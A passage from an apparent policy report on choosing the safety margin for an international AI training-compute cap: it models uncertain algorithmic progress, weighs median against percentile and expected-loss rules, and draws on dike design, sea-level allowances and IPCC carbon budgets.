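where r₁ is the progress in the first year, r₂ the progress in the second, and so on. The cap fails if G is larger than the margin M. If M equals the 90th percentile of G, there is a one-in-ten chance that the margin is too small, provided the planner has the distribution and the danger level right.

### From an interval to a distribution

Scher, for example, estimates catch-up progress at 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. In OOMs, the middle value is 1.30 and the interval runs from 0.30 to 2.30, exactly 1 OOM on either side, so a normal distribution fits it. The middle 80% of a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, so the standard deviation is 1 / 1.28, or 0.78 OOMs.

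Scher gave three numbers, not a full distribution, so the normal shape is an assumption. It makes a rate 1 OOM above the median as likely as a rate 1 OOM below it. It also makes extreme rates rare, with a 1% chance that r exceeds 3.1 OOMs a year (about 1,300-fold).

The curve also gives a 4.8% chance that r is negative, which would mean that matching a given capability takes more compute each year. This can't happen by Scher's measure, because he tracked efficiency records, which can't get worse. The flaw matters little in a single year, since replacing every negative value with zero doesn't change the median or the 90th percentile.

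### Constant or independent yearly rates

The range for one year doesn't determine the range for two. Suppose first that r has one true value that stays the same throughout the margin period, and nobody knows what it is. If it is 2.30 this year, it will be 2.30 next year as well, and the error in a planner's estimate grows in proportion to T:

standard deviation of G = 0.78 × T

Now suppose that each year's rate is a fresh draw from the same distribution. A fast year will often be followed by a slower one, so some of the variation cancels out:

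standard deviation of G = 0.78 × √T

The chance that progress is at least 200-fold in both of the first two years is 10% if the rate is constant and 1% if each year's rate is independent. Since the 90th percentile for one year is 1 OOM above the median, the 90th percentile for T years is 1.30 × T + T OOMs if the rate is constant and 1.30 × T + √T OOMs if the rates are independent. The middle column of percentiles in the table assumes that half of the yearly variance comes from an unknown constant rate and half from independent variation.

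| Years | Median total (OOMs) | 90th percentile, constant rate | 90th percentile, half and half | 90th percentile, independent rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 4.60 | 4.33 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 3.90 | 6.90 | 6.35 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 6.51 | 11.51 | 10.38 | 8.74 |

The choice between the extremes changes the 90th percentile by 0.6 OOMs (about a factor of four) over two years and by 2.8 OOMs (nearly 600-fold) over five. Epoch AI's narrower estimate from February 2026 (1.0 OOM a year, with an 80% interval of 0.30 to 1.70) gives two-year 90th percentiles of 3.4 and 3.0 OOMs for the two extremes.

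The constant case describes uncertainty about the true rate. Much of the disagreement about r comes from differences in method, which persist from year to year. If Scher's method overstates progress this year, it will probably overstate it next year too, so the errors don't cancel over time. The independent case describes real variation from year to year, such as a lucky discovery one year and a failed training run the next.

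Real forecasts contain both. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, because a bad year shifts the starting point for every later year. Subtracting their forecast from the outcome gives

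forecast error = (true rate − estimated rate) × T + sum of T yearly shocks

If the forecaster estimates the yearly rate by averaging m years of past changes, and each yearly shock is independent with variance K², the error in the forecast total change over T years has variance K² × (T²/m + T). The first term comes from error in the estimated rate, and the second comes from future shocks. The first term is larger once T exceeds m, so with few years of data, uncertainty about the rate soon becomes the main source of error.

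Scher's data cover about two and a half years. If his interval reflected only this kind of sampling error, the 90th percentile for two years would be 4.2 OOMs. But more years of data would not remove a bias in the benchmarks, so the true figure is probably closer to the constant case. Farmer and Lafond also found that shocks tend to be followed by shocks in the same direction, which widens the distribution further. Their evidence comes from the costs of products such as solar panels, so it supports the structure of the calculation more than it supports any particular number for AI.

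Economists face a similar choice with interest rates. Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, show that an uncertain rate changes the value of distant costs much more when the rate is highly correlated over time. The earlier working paper, *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), used two centuries of American data, which were not enough to distinguish a rate that wanders freely from one that returns to its average. A few years of AI data are even less likely to be enough. For margin periods of two or three years, the constant case is the safer default and, if wrong, overstates the 90th percentile by at most 0.6 OOMs over two years.

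### Why the median and the mean differ

"Average" progress in a rule can mean several things. Suppose progress next year is equally likely to be 2-fold or 200-fold. Averaging the two factors gives 101-fold. Averaging them in orders of magnitude (OOMs) gives 1.30, or about 20-fold. Averaging the share of compute still needed (50% and 0.5%) gives about 25%, or about 4-fold.

The normal distribution above happens to give almost the same three answers. Its median is 20-fold, and so is its mean when calculated in OOMs, because the curve is symmetric. The mean of the factors is

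20 × e^((2.303 × 0.78)² / 2)

or about 100-fold. Here 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10, which converts OOMs to natural logarithms. The mean is so high because a few enormous gains outweigh many small ones. The fastest 10% of outcomes supply about 70% of it.

The gap between the mean and the median grows with time. Over two years, median progress is 400-fold in both cases, but the mean factor is about 10,000-fold if yearly rates are independent and 250,000-fold if the rate is constant. The larger figure is 5.4 OOMs, above the 95th percentile of 5.2. A central rule that used the mean factor would therefore set a wider margin than many tail rules, and most of that margin would depend on the upper tail of the distribution, which nobody can check. To describe typical progress, a central rule should use the median or the mean in OOMs.

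### Sudden jumps

Both cases assume that progress in any one year is a draw from a smooth curve. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is more punctuated, with rare changes of architecture interrupting long periods of small refinements. The best-studied example is the transformer. In the 2024 baseline study, Ho and colleagues estimate its gain at the 7.2-fold (0.86 OOMs) mentioned earlier, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7 (0.52 to 1.66 OOMs). That gain equals nearly two years of progress at the rate they measured.

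Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about 77-fold (1.89 OOMs) at 2017 compute levels. They model the gain as growing steeply with the size of the training run, whereas in the 2024 study it is almost the same at 10^22 FLOP (6.6-fold) as at 10^25. If the steeper curve is right, the size of the next jump under a cap will depend on where the cap is set.

Estimates of how often jumps occur are mostly guesswork. If the transformer counts as the only jump in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, the chance of a jump in any two-year period is about 17%. If reasoning models count as a second jump and the period extends to 2025, the chance is about 26%. The table uses an illustrative 20% chance and adds the jump to two years of progress at an unknown constant rate.

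| Possible jump (20% chance in two years) | Median total (OOMs) | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.60 | 4.60 |
| 7.2-fold | 2.77 | 4.82 |
| 77-fold | 2.94 | 5.23 |

A 20% chance of a jump the size of Ho and colleagues' estimate adds only 0.2 OOMs to the 90th percentile, because Scher's range is already so wide. It would matter much more to a planner who was confident about the rate. If r were known to be 1.30 apart from any jump, the same chance would raise the 90th percentile from 2.60 to 3.46 OOMs.

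Adding jumps separately also risks counting one twice, because Scher's estimate may already include about 0.4 OOMs a year from the tenfold gain that reasoning models brought. Removing that and adding a 20% chance of another tenfold jump gives a median of 2.0 OOMs and a 90th percentile of 4.1. Modelling jumps separately can therefore reduce the margin as well as increase it.

### A rate that changes

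The rate may also change during the margin period. *Rosetta Stone* (Ho et al.) fitted two joined lines to the capability scores of frontier models and found a break in April 2024. Scores rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as fast. This evidence is fairly weak, because the same test found a break in 38% of simulated histories that had none. It also concerns capability growth rather than r.

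Past growth doesn't rule out a slowdown either. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of modern transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to the older LSTM design, but doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A planner could extrapolate the first trend correctly and still see no improvement over the models that exist when the cap begins.

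A simple way to allow for both a slowdown and an acceleration is to mix three scenarios. In the slowdown, a shortage of data or experiments halves the central rate to 0.65 OOMs a year. In the trend scenario, the central rate stays at 1.30. In the acceleration, AI research assistance doubles it to 2.60. Within each scenario, the rate is constant but unknown, with a standard deviation of 0.4. This is about half of Scher's because the differences between scenarios account for part of the spread.

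All these numbers, including the weights, are illustrative. The table keeps the slowdown at 25% and moves weight from the trend to the acceleration.

| Weight on acceleration | Weight on trend | Median two-year total (OOMs) | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 2.33 | 3.49 | 3.80 |
| 5% | 70% | 2.37 | 3.76 | 4.41 |
| 10% | 65% | 2.43 | 4.27 | 5.21 |
| 20% | 55% | 2.56 | 5.20 | 5.74 |
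| 30% | 45% | 2.75 | 5.54 | 5.97 |

Raising the weight on acceleration from 5% to 20% adds 0.19 OOMs to the median and 1.44 OOMs to the 90th percentile. The median barely moves because most of the weight stays on slowdown and trend. The 90th percentile is the cutoff for the fastest tenth of outcomes, and once acceleration has more than 10% of the weight, almost all of those outcomes are accelerated futures. The 95th percentile rises in the same way at a lower weight, around 5%.

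A tail rule therefore depends heavily on whether the planner thinks acceleration is more or less likely than the tail the rule is meant to cover. No source in this field gives that probability, and the 49% of simulations that ended in an explosion in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* can't be used in its place. Giving acceleration a weight of about 12% produces a 90th percentile of 4.6 OOMs, the same as Scher's interval with a constant rate, so a planner who thinks acceleration is much more likely than that would need a wider distribution than his.

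The table also assumes the faster rate applies from the first day. If the rate were 1.30 in the first year and doubled only in the second, the central total would be 3.9 OOMs instead of 5.2.

### Is the fast tail too thin?

Other kinds of algorithms offer a rough check on the normal curve. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 algorithm families, each a set of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. Of the 110 families for which they calculated yearly rates of improvement, just under half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year (11-fold, or 1.04 OOMs). For problems with a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year, or 0.06 OOMs.

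A normal curve doesn't fit that pattern, because one with the same median and 14% of families above 1.04 OOMs would also have 47% of families getting worse each year. The real distribution has a large cluster near zero and a long tail of fast improvers. Progress within a family was also uneven, with most years bringing no improvement and a few bringing a large one, since the average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

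The comparison is limited because Sherry and Thompson counted only exact algorithms with guaranteed solutions, and the fastest families usually owed their rates to a single change that made an almost impossible calculation practical. AI training combines many methods that improve at the same time, so its overall progress should be smoother. The spread across families also shows how much rates differ between problems, whereas a planner needs to know how much one field's rate could differ from its estimate. Scher's median would already put AI training among the fastest 14% of families.

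The study still gives a reason to try a curve that rules out negative progress and has a longer fast tail. *Efficiency vs Capability* uses one for its own efficiency estimate, drawing the yearly rate from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed. Fitting such a curve to Scher's median and 90th percentile, again with a constant rate, gives these two-year totals:

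| Percentile | Normal rate (OOMs) | Log-normal rate (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 90th | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 95th | 5.17 | 5.41 |
| 99th | 6.23 | 7.33 |

The log-normal curve fits Scher's slow end badly, since its 10th percentile is about fivefold a year and his is twofold. At the fast end, the two curves differ by only 0.24 OOMs at the 95th percentile but by 1.1 at the 99th. The choice between them therefore matters little for a 95th-percentile margin but would mostly determine a 99th-percentile one, because we can't tell from a few years of data how often a one-in-a-hundred rate occurs.

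## How large are the margins that central and pessimistic rules give?

To get a margin from a distribution of total progress G, the planner needs a rule for reducing the distribution to one number. Two planners who agree on every percentile of G can still choose caps that differ by a factor of 100 because they use different rules.

The median rule sets the margin M at the 50th percentile of G, so progress is as likely to exceed the margin as to stay within it. The mean rule uses the average of G in orders of magnitude (OOMs), which equals the median when the distribution is symmetric. A percentile rule starts from ε, the largest chance of failure that the parties will accept, and takes the smallest M for which

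P(G > M) ≤ ε

If ε is 10%, M is the 90th percentile. A worst-case rule sets M at the fastest progress anyone thinks possible. A minimum-expected-loss rule assigns a loss to errors in each direction and picks the M with the lowest average loss.

The worst-case rule works only if progress has an upper limit, and nobody knows of one. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) explains that Dutch engineers had the same problem. They found no practical upper limit to the height of a flood, so the sea could overtop any dike. A planner could instead use the fastest rate on record, the 30,000-fold yearly fall from Scher's line for 45 points. That line begins with the unusually compute-hungry Grok 3, so one atypical model would determine the treaty's cap. Over two years, the fall comes to 9 OOMs. With a danger level of 10^26 FLOP, the cap would be about 10^17 FLOP, which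 a single H100 chip could reach in five minutes.

### Margins for a two-year period

The table compares the other rules for a two-year margin period and an assumed danger level of 10^26 FLOP. Its figures assume that the yearly rate is constant but unknown, which is the safer default according to the previous section.

| Estimate | Rule | Margin (OOMs) | Cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | central estimate | 0.86 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
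| Ho and colleagues (2024) | upper 95% limit | 1.6 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | central estimate | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Scher | median | 2.6 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 90th percentile | 3.4 | 4.0 × 10^22 |
| Scher | 90th percentile | 4.6 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Scher | mean of the factors | 5.4 | 4 × 10^20 |

The choice of estimate can matter more than the choice of rule. Moving from the central to the pessimistic rule adds about 0.75 OOMs to the margin with Ho and colleagues' figures and 2.0 with Scher's. Switching from Ho and colleagues' figures to Scher's adds 1.7 OOMs under the central rule and 3.0 under the pessimistic one. A planner who uses Ho and colleagues' upper limit, which only 2.5% of their distribution exceeds, would still set a cap ten times as high as one based on Scher's median.

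If the danger level is 10^26 FLOP, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would leave a margin of two orders of magnitude. Two years of progress would almost never exceed that margin on Ho and colleagues' interval, but the chance would be 50% on Epoch AI's estimate and 65% on Scher's.

Catch-up is usually the main threat to a cap, so Scher's and Epoch AI's figures suit a planner's needs better than the 2024 pretraining figures. A planner who can't decide between Scher's estimate and that of Ho and colleagues could weight them equally. If both distributions are roughly normal, the combined median is 1.2 OOMs and the combined 90th percentile is 3.9. Compared with Scher's estimate alone, adding the slower estimate cuts the median by more than half but lowers the 90th percentile by only 0.7 OOMs. A tail rule therefore gives some protection against trusting an estimate that turns out to be too low.

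### Choosing the percentile from the costs

The minimum-expected-loss rule gives a reason for choosing one percentile over another. Shops use the same reasoning when they order stock. In a teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop loses $15 on each Christmas ornament it can't sell at full price and forgoes $25 on each one it could have sold but didn't order. It should keep adding to the order as long as the chance of selling one more is at least 15 / (15 + 25), or 37.5%, which puts the order at about the 62.5th percentile of demand.

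For a cap, suppose that a shortfall costs a for every OOM by which progress exceeds the margin, and that excess margin costs b for every OOM that turns out to be unnecessary. Let F(M) be the probability that progress stays within M. Now raise the margin by a small amount, δ. If progress would have exceeded the old margin, which has probability 1 − F(M), the change saves a × δ. Otherwise it costs b × δ. The planner should keep raising M until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

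a × (1 − F(M)) = b × F(M)

F(M) = a / (a + b)

If a shortfall is nine times as bad as an excess, the best margin is the 90th percentile. A ratio of 19 to 1 gives the 95th, and 99 to 1 gives the 99th. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (Keller, Parent and Pasanisi, 2010) gives the same formula and shows that the mean is best when the loss grows with the square of the error. Its example, which concerns a dike, measures errors in orders of magnitude and treats underestimating the chance of a flood as nine times as bad as overestimating it.

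If b applies to the whole margin and not only to the unneeded part, as in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, the best percentile changes slightly, to 1 − b/a. A 10 to 1 ratio of a to b then gives the 90th percentile.

The median rule assumes that a cap ten times too high is no worse than one ten times too low, so it is not neutral. A planner who disagrees can choose between the median and the 90th percentile without knowing exactly how much worse one error is than the other. Under a normal distribution, the 90th percentile has a lower expected loss whenever a shortfall in the margin is more than about 2.6 times as bad as an excess of the same size.

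### When any failure is catastrophic

The formula assumes that a shortfall of two OOMs is twice as bad as a shortfall of one, which makes little sense for some dangers. If the cap is meant to prevent superintelligence and someone builds it with less compute than the cap allows, it hardly matters whether the limit was 3 times or 300 times too high.

Van Dantzig made the corresponding assumption for floods. As long as the sea stayed below the dike, nothing was lost, and if it rose higher, everything on the land behind the dike was. For a cap, let K be the fixed loss if progress exceeds the margin at any time in the period, and let b be the cost of each OOM of margin. The expected cost is

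K × P(G > M) + b × M

Adding a little margin, δ, costs b × δ. It also removes a thin slice of the distribution from the outcomes that lead to failure. The slice has probability f(M) × δ, where f is the probability density, the height of the curve at M. The planner should keep adding margin until

K × f(M) = b

This applies beyond the most likely outcome, where the curve is falling. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization* still teaches van Dantzig's method for choosing a failure probability when the designer can pick any height.

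The table applies the condition to Scher's estimate over two years. K is in OOMs of margin, so K = 100 means that a failed cap would be as bad as giving up 100 OOMs, with a loss of b for each. The log-normal curve is the one from the previous section, which has the longer tail toward fast progress.

| Loss if the cap fails (K / b) | Best margin, normal curve (OOMs) | Best margin, log-normal curve (OOMs) |
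|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 13.0 |

On the normal curve, the 90th percentile is the best choice only if K is about 9 times b, the 95th only if K is 15 times b, and the 99th only if K is 59 times b. If K is less than about 5 times b, the best choice is no margin, because a useful margin would do more harm than it prevents. Someone who expects a failed cap to end in human extinction would presumably put K at thousands of times b or more, which would make even the 99th percentile too lax.

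The margin grows much more slowly than K. On the normal curve in the table, raising K a thousandfold, from 10 to 10,000 times b, less than doubles the margin. Van Dantzig's solution has the same property. At Hook of Holland, a sea level 0.75 metres higher was about ten times rarer, so a tenfold larger potential loss justified raising the dike by only 0.75 metres.

The shape of the tail matters more as K rises. The two curves give nearly the same margin when K is 10 times b, but differ by more than 4 OOMs when K is 10,000 times b. We have no data that could distinguish the curves that far out. The calculation also assumes that every OOM of margin is equally burdensome, which can't be true once a cap is low enough to interfere with ordinary computing or too low for inspectors to verify reliably. For very large K, then, the formula supports the lowest workable cap, but its exact output means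 little.

A fixed ε has another weakness if the stakes change over time. CPB's *Optimal safety standards dike ring areas*, from the Dutch government's economic research bureau, calls van Dantzig's solution incomplete and wrong. He let the value of the land grow but still aimed for a fixed chance of flooding after each investment, whereas the best strategy controls the expected yearly loss. For a cap, K could rise during the margin period if more chips became available to run a dangerous system. The parties would then need a lower chance of failure to keep the expected loss the same.

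### The case for central rules

Critics of pessimistic estimates think caution should be kept out of forecasts. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) looked at how American agencies regulated substances that might cause cancer. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency usually saw only a "plausible upper bound" on the risk, without the range of plausible risks or the most likely figure. Few knew how many cautious assumptions had gone into the bound.

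The National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* adds the political objection that if an assessment produces one number from cautious assumptions, whoever chooses the assumptions determines the policy. An expert panel that gave treaty negotiators only a 95th percentile would in effect have chosen the cap for them.

Pessimistic rules also leave governments more room to argue for a convenient number than a median rule does, because they have to choose which percentile to use. The 80th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles all sound prudent, but on Scher's estimate the cap for the 99th is about 200 times lower than the cap for the 80th. A government that wants a low limit, perhaps to hold back a competitor's industry, could argue for the 99th, while one with large AI companies could argue for the 80th.

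A median is also easier to check. If the parties forecast progress for ten successive margin periods, about five of the outcomes should exceed the median. Progress should exceed a 95th percentile only once in twenty periods, or once in 40 years with two-year periods, so nobody would learn in time whether the experts had placed it correctly.

A cap set at Scher's 90th percentile can also be wasteful. If progress follows his median for two years, the cap will be 100 times lower than it needed to be, even at the end of the period.

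Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that excess caution can increase danger. In their example, a regulator must choose between two chemicals. Chemical A gives one person in 10,000 cancer. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of giving one person in 1,000 cancer. A regulator who looks only at upper bounds will choose A, although B causes half as many cancers on average. Similarly, governments that use their limited political capital to add another OOM of margin to a cap may have less left for monitoring chips or securing the weights of existing models, even though those measures might reduce the risk more.

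### The case for pessimistic rules

The opposing case starts from the point that one error can be worse than the other. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (Finkel, 1994) gives the example of a traveller who hears that the queue at the airport ticket desk might take anywhere from no time to 20 minutes. She allows more than the average time because she would much rather arrive ten minutes early than ten minutes late.

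With a compute cap, the difference is greater because only a cap that is too low is easy to correct. Governments can raise it, and developers will have lost some time and some useful products. If the cap is too high and someone trains a dangerous system, lowering it afterwards may do little good.

A median margin also has, by construction, a 50% chance of running out before the two years are over. On Scher's estimate, it has a 10% chance of running out within 14 months. When the margin proves too small, the cap ends up about 18 times too high on average (geometric mean). A 90th-percentile margin cuts the average shortfall across all outcomes from 0.62 OOMs to 0.07, but raises the average excess from 0.62 OOMs to 2.07.

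Finkel denies that central estimates are free of value judgements. Choosing the most likely value maximises the chance of being exactly right, however harmful an error would be. Choosing the median makes overestimates and underestimates equally likely but ignores their size, while choosing the mean takes both likelihood and size into account. These values can be far apart. On Scher's estimate, the mean of the factors is further from the median than the 90th percentile is. A central rule therefore also leaves room to pick a convenient number unless the treaty specifies which average to use.

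The mean can be about as cautious as a tail percentile. In Finkel's example of a risk that is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, the mean is 14 times the median, close to the 90th percentile at 19 times. With a factor of 25, the mean roughly coincides with the 95th percentile. Even someone with no aversion to risk could therefore want a margin in the tail if the harm is proportional to the factor by which progress exceeds expectations. If the harm is instead proportional to the number of OOMs, this argument doesn't apply, and the case for the tail depends on the cost ratio.

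### Where the two sides disagree

Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that people may reasonably pay extra to avoid a bad outcome. They give the example of a homeowner who pays $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a one-in-a-thousand fire, although the expected loss is only $100. They object to pretending that the fire is more likely than it is. The minimum-expected-loss rule keeps caution out of the forecast, since experts supply an honest distribution and negotiators openly decide how much worse a shortfall is than an excess. So a 90th-percentile margin derived from a stated ratio of 9 to 1 does not exaggerate the forecast.

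Some of Nichols and Zeckhauser's other arguments apply less well to compute than to chemicals. An agency regulates many substances, and uneven caution can lead it to control a small risk more strictly than a large one. A cap is a single decision, so it can't cause that mistake, though it still takes political effort that could go to other safeguards. They also point out that cancers from pollution are few and scattered. A failed cap could cause one very large loss, and the treaty's parties, unlike a regulator of hundreds of chemicals, could not count on errors in different cases to offset each other.

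The objection about hidden judgements is stronger, but it applies to how experts report their results. The National Academies' paper takes up Finkel's airport example and suggests telling the traveller how long the drive normally takes, how likely various delays are and how small the chance is of needing more than an hour, so that she can decide when to leave. Experts could likewise give treaty negotiators the full distribution of G. The negotiators would still have to write one number into the treaty, so somebody has to choose ε. Agreeing on ε before seeing the estimates would make it harder for anyone to pick the value that produces the cap they want.

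### How well do the data fix the tail?

The most serious problem for pessimistic rules is that nobody knows where the tail of the distribution is. For example, Ho and colleagues' data on pretraining support very different upper limits.

| Version of the 2024 estimate | Central two-year margin (OOMs) | Margin at the upper 95% limit (OOMs) | Cap at the upper limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 0.86 | 1.6 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
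| Epoch AI's later recalculation | 0.95 | 3.6 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Ten best equations pooled | 0.93 | 4.8 | 1.5 × 10^21 |

The central margins differ by less than 0.1 OOMs, but the upper ones differ by 3.2, so caps based on the two upper limits would differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Scher's upper limit has even less statistical support, because he chose his interval by judgement after looking at his own results and other people's. The evidence is too imprecise to support a treaty that promises 95% protection.

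This counts against trusting any particular 95th percentile, but it is a poor reason to use the median. The three versions give different probabilities of fast progress, and a median margin doesn't allow for any of them. A stable central estimate can also be wrong. The old figure of threefold a year gives a two-year margin of 0.95 OOMs, while Epoch AI's 2026 estimate gives 2.0, more than the original upper limit of 1.6. A planner who relied on the older figure would have set the cap about ten times too high by the newer estimate.

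Using a moderate percentile is sensible. The 90th is the highest percentile that Scher and Epoch AI stated, as the upper end of their 80% intervals. Any higher percentile depends on the curve someone else fits to their numbers.

Finkel distinguishes the level of caution from the amount. The level is the percentile, and the amount is how far that percentile is from the centre. If better measurements halved the uncertainty in Scher's yearly rate, the 90th-percentile margin would fall from 4.6 to 3.6 OOMs while the chance of failure stayed at 10%. Developers who wanted a higher cap would then have a reason to share data on their training runs.

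### Adding uncertainty about the danger level

All of these margins take the danger level D as known. In fact it may be even less certain than the rate of progress. The cap is safe only if

log₁₀(cap) ≤ log₁₀(D) − G

so an error in D has the same effect as an error in G. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is

s = √(s_G² + s_D²)

where s_G is the standard deviation of total progress and s_D is that of the danger level, both in OOMs. On Scher's estimate, s_G is 1.56 for two years. Suppose s_D is 1.0, which means a 90% chance that the true danger level is between about 2 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This value is only illustrative. The combined standard deviation is then 1.85.

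The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. A planner might work out a separate 95th-percentile allowance for each uncertainty and add them up:

| Method | Allowance above the central 2.6 OOMs | Total margin (OOMs) | Chance that the cap holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only, D treated as known | 2.6 | 5.2 | 92% |
| Both uncertainties combined as squares | 3.0 | 5.7 | 95% |
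| Two separate 95th percentiles added | 4.2 | 6.8 | 99% |

Adding the two allowances lowers the cap by a further factor of 14 and gives about 99% protection, because very fast progress and a very low danger level are unlikely to occur together. The National Academies call it "compounding conservatism" when several cautious choices together produce more caution than anyone intended. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of a risk that is the product of five factors. If assessors double each one to be safe, they overstate the risk 32-fold.

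Van Dantzig had only rough figures for the cost of the dikes, the value of the land and the rate at which the dikes were sinking. When he used the most unfavourable reasonable value for every figure at once, he got a dike height of 6.73 metres. He thought that combination too pessimistic and settled on about 6 metres.

Using the median for everything is the opposite mistake, because a central rule gives the same 2.6 OOMs whether D is uncertain by a factor of two or a thousand. For a planner who trusts Ho and colleagues' narrow interval, nearly all the risk comes from D, since their figures imply a two-year standard deviation of only about 0.4 OOMs for algorithmic progress. Including D's uncertainty raises that planner's 90th-percentile margin from about 1.3 to 2.2 OOMs. It adds only 0.4 OOMs for a planner who uses Scher's much wider range.

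The errors in r and D may not be independent, because both estimates rely on figures for how much compute recent models used. If those figures are too high, progress looks slower and the danger level looks higher than they really are, and both errors push the cap up. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 95th-percentile allowance rises from 3.0 to 3.7 OOMs. If they were perfectly correlated, adding the two separate allowances would be exactly right.

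## How do other fields set margins against an uncertain rate of change?

Van Dantzig had to allow for storm surges of unknown height. Engineers who build sea walls today must also allow for the sea rising at a rate nobody can predict exactly. Climate negotiators face a similar problem when they decide how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit. Both fields have ways of turning an uncertain rate into a single number, and climate economists have argued at length about how much weight to give the worst outcomes.

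### Hunter's allowance for sea-level rise

Hunter (2012), in *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise*, proposed raising a sea wall just enough to keep the expected number of floods the same as before the sea rose. This increase falls between the central forecast of sea-level rise and the highest rise anyone thinks possible.

The rule depends on how quickly floods become rarer with height. In most places, raising a wall by a certain height, λ, divides the expected number of floods by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e), whatever the wall's original height. Each λ of rise in average sea level multiplies that number by the same factor.

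In Sydney, λ is about 0.065 metres. If the sea rose 0.168 metres more than forecast, floods would become 13 times as frequent, and if it rose 0.168 metres less, they would become 13 times rarer. These errors don't cancel out, because the average of 13 and 1/13 is about 6.5. A wall raised only by the mean forecast would therefore flood more often, on average, than it used to. If the rise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the extra height that corrects for this is σ² / (2λ):

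allowance = mean rise + σ² / (2λ)

One of Hunter's projections for 1990 to 2100 has a mean sea-level rise of 0.542 metres and a standard deviation of 0.168 metres. Sydney's allowance is then 0.542 + 0.168² / (2 × 0.065), or 0.76 metres. If Sydney raised its walls only by the mean, it could expect almost 30 times as many floods as before.

| Place | λ (metres) | Allowance (metres) | Percentile of the forecast rise |
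|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.16 | 0.63 | 70th |
| Sydney | 0.065 | 0.76 | 90th |
| Cristóbal, Panama | 0.038 | 0.91 | 99th |

All three allowances are above the central forecast of 0.54 metres and well below 2.0 metres, which Hunter cites as a physical upper limit for this century. The percentile follows from λ, so it differs from place to place and nobody has to choose it. The allowance depends heavily on the forecast. Hunter's other projection, based on newer research, has a mean of 1.0 metre and roughly doubles Sydney's allowance to 1.57 metres.

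The Met Office, Britain's weather service, has adopted the method. Its *Hunter-style Sea-Level Rise Allowances* cover the years from 2040 onwards, because natural fluctuations may matter more over shorter periods.

### What λ would mean for compute

For a compute cap, λ would be the number of OOMs governments would have to lower the cap by to make a dangerous training run 2.7 times less likely. The margin would be the mean total progress plus σ² / (2λ), where σ is the standard deviation of total progress. The table applies this formula to the two-year estimates used earlier, for several illustrative values of λ.

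| λ (OOMs) | Fall in risk from a cap ten times lower | Margin, Scher (OOMs) | Margin, Epoch AI (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55-fold | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.43 | 10-fold | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.6-fold | 3.2 | 2.3 |

In the second row, risk is proportional to the compute the cap allows. Hunter's rule then gives the same margin as the mean of the factors, which is 5.4 OOMs on Scher's estimate. With a λ of 2, the margin is only 0.6 OOMs above Scher's median.

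We don't know which row is right. Hunter fitted λ to 198 tide-gauge records, each covering at least 30 years of high and low water. We have no comparable record of how often training runs of different sizes produce the systems a treaty would ban. λ may also depend on where the cap is set. If the danger level is uncertain by the illustrative 1 OOM used earlier, λ is about 1.25 for a cap in the middle of the range and 0.5 for a cap with a 5% chance of being too high.

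Two other features of the rule suit sea walls better than caps. It keeps the risk where it was before the sea rose, which helps only if that risk was acceptable. It also measures risk by the expected number of floods, because a city can flood many times and Hunter wanted each flood to count. With a cap, the first failure may be the only one that matters. Hunter's formula would then exaggerate the danger from very fast progress, because the expected number of failures can grow without limit while the chance of at least one failure can't exceed 100%.

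### Carbon budgets at different odds

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping global warming below a chosen limit. Warming is nearly proportional to total emissions, but the exact ratio is uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, puts it at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* therefore gives five budgets for each temperature limit, counted from the start of 2020:

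| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5 °C (billion tonnes) | 1.7 °C (billion tonnes) | 2.0 °C (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 900 | 1,450 | 2,300 |
| 33% | 650 | 1,050 | 1,700 |
| 50% | 500 | 850 | 1,350 |
| 67% | 400 | 700 | 1,150 |
| 83% | 300 | 550 | 900 |

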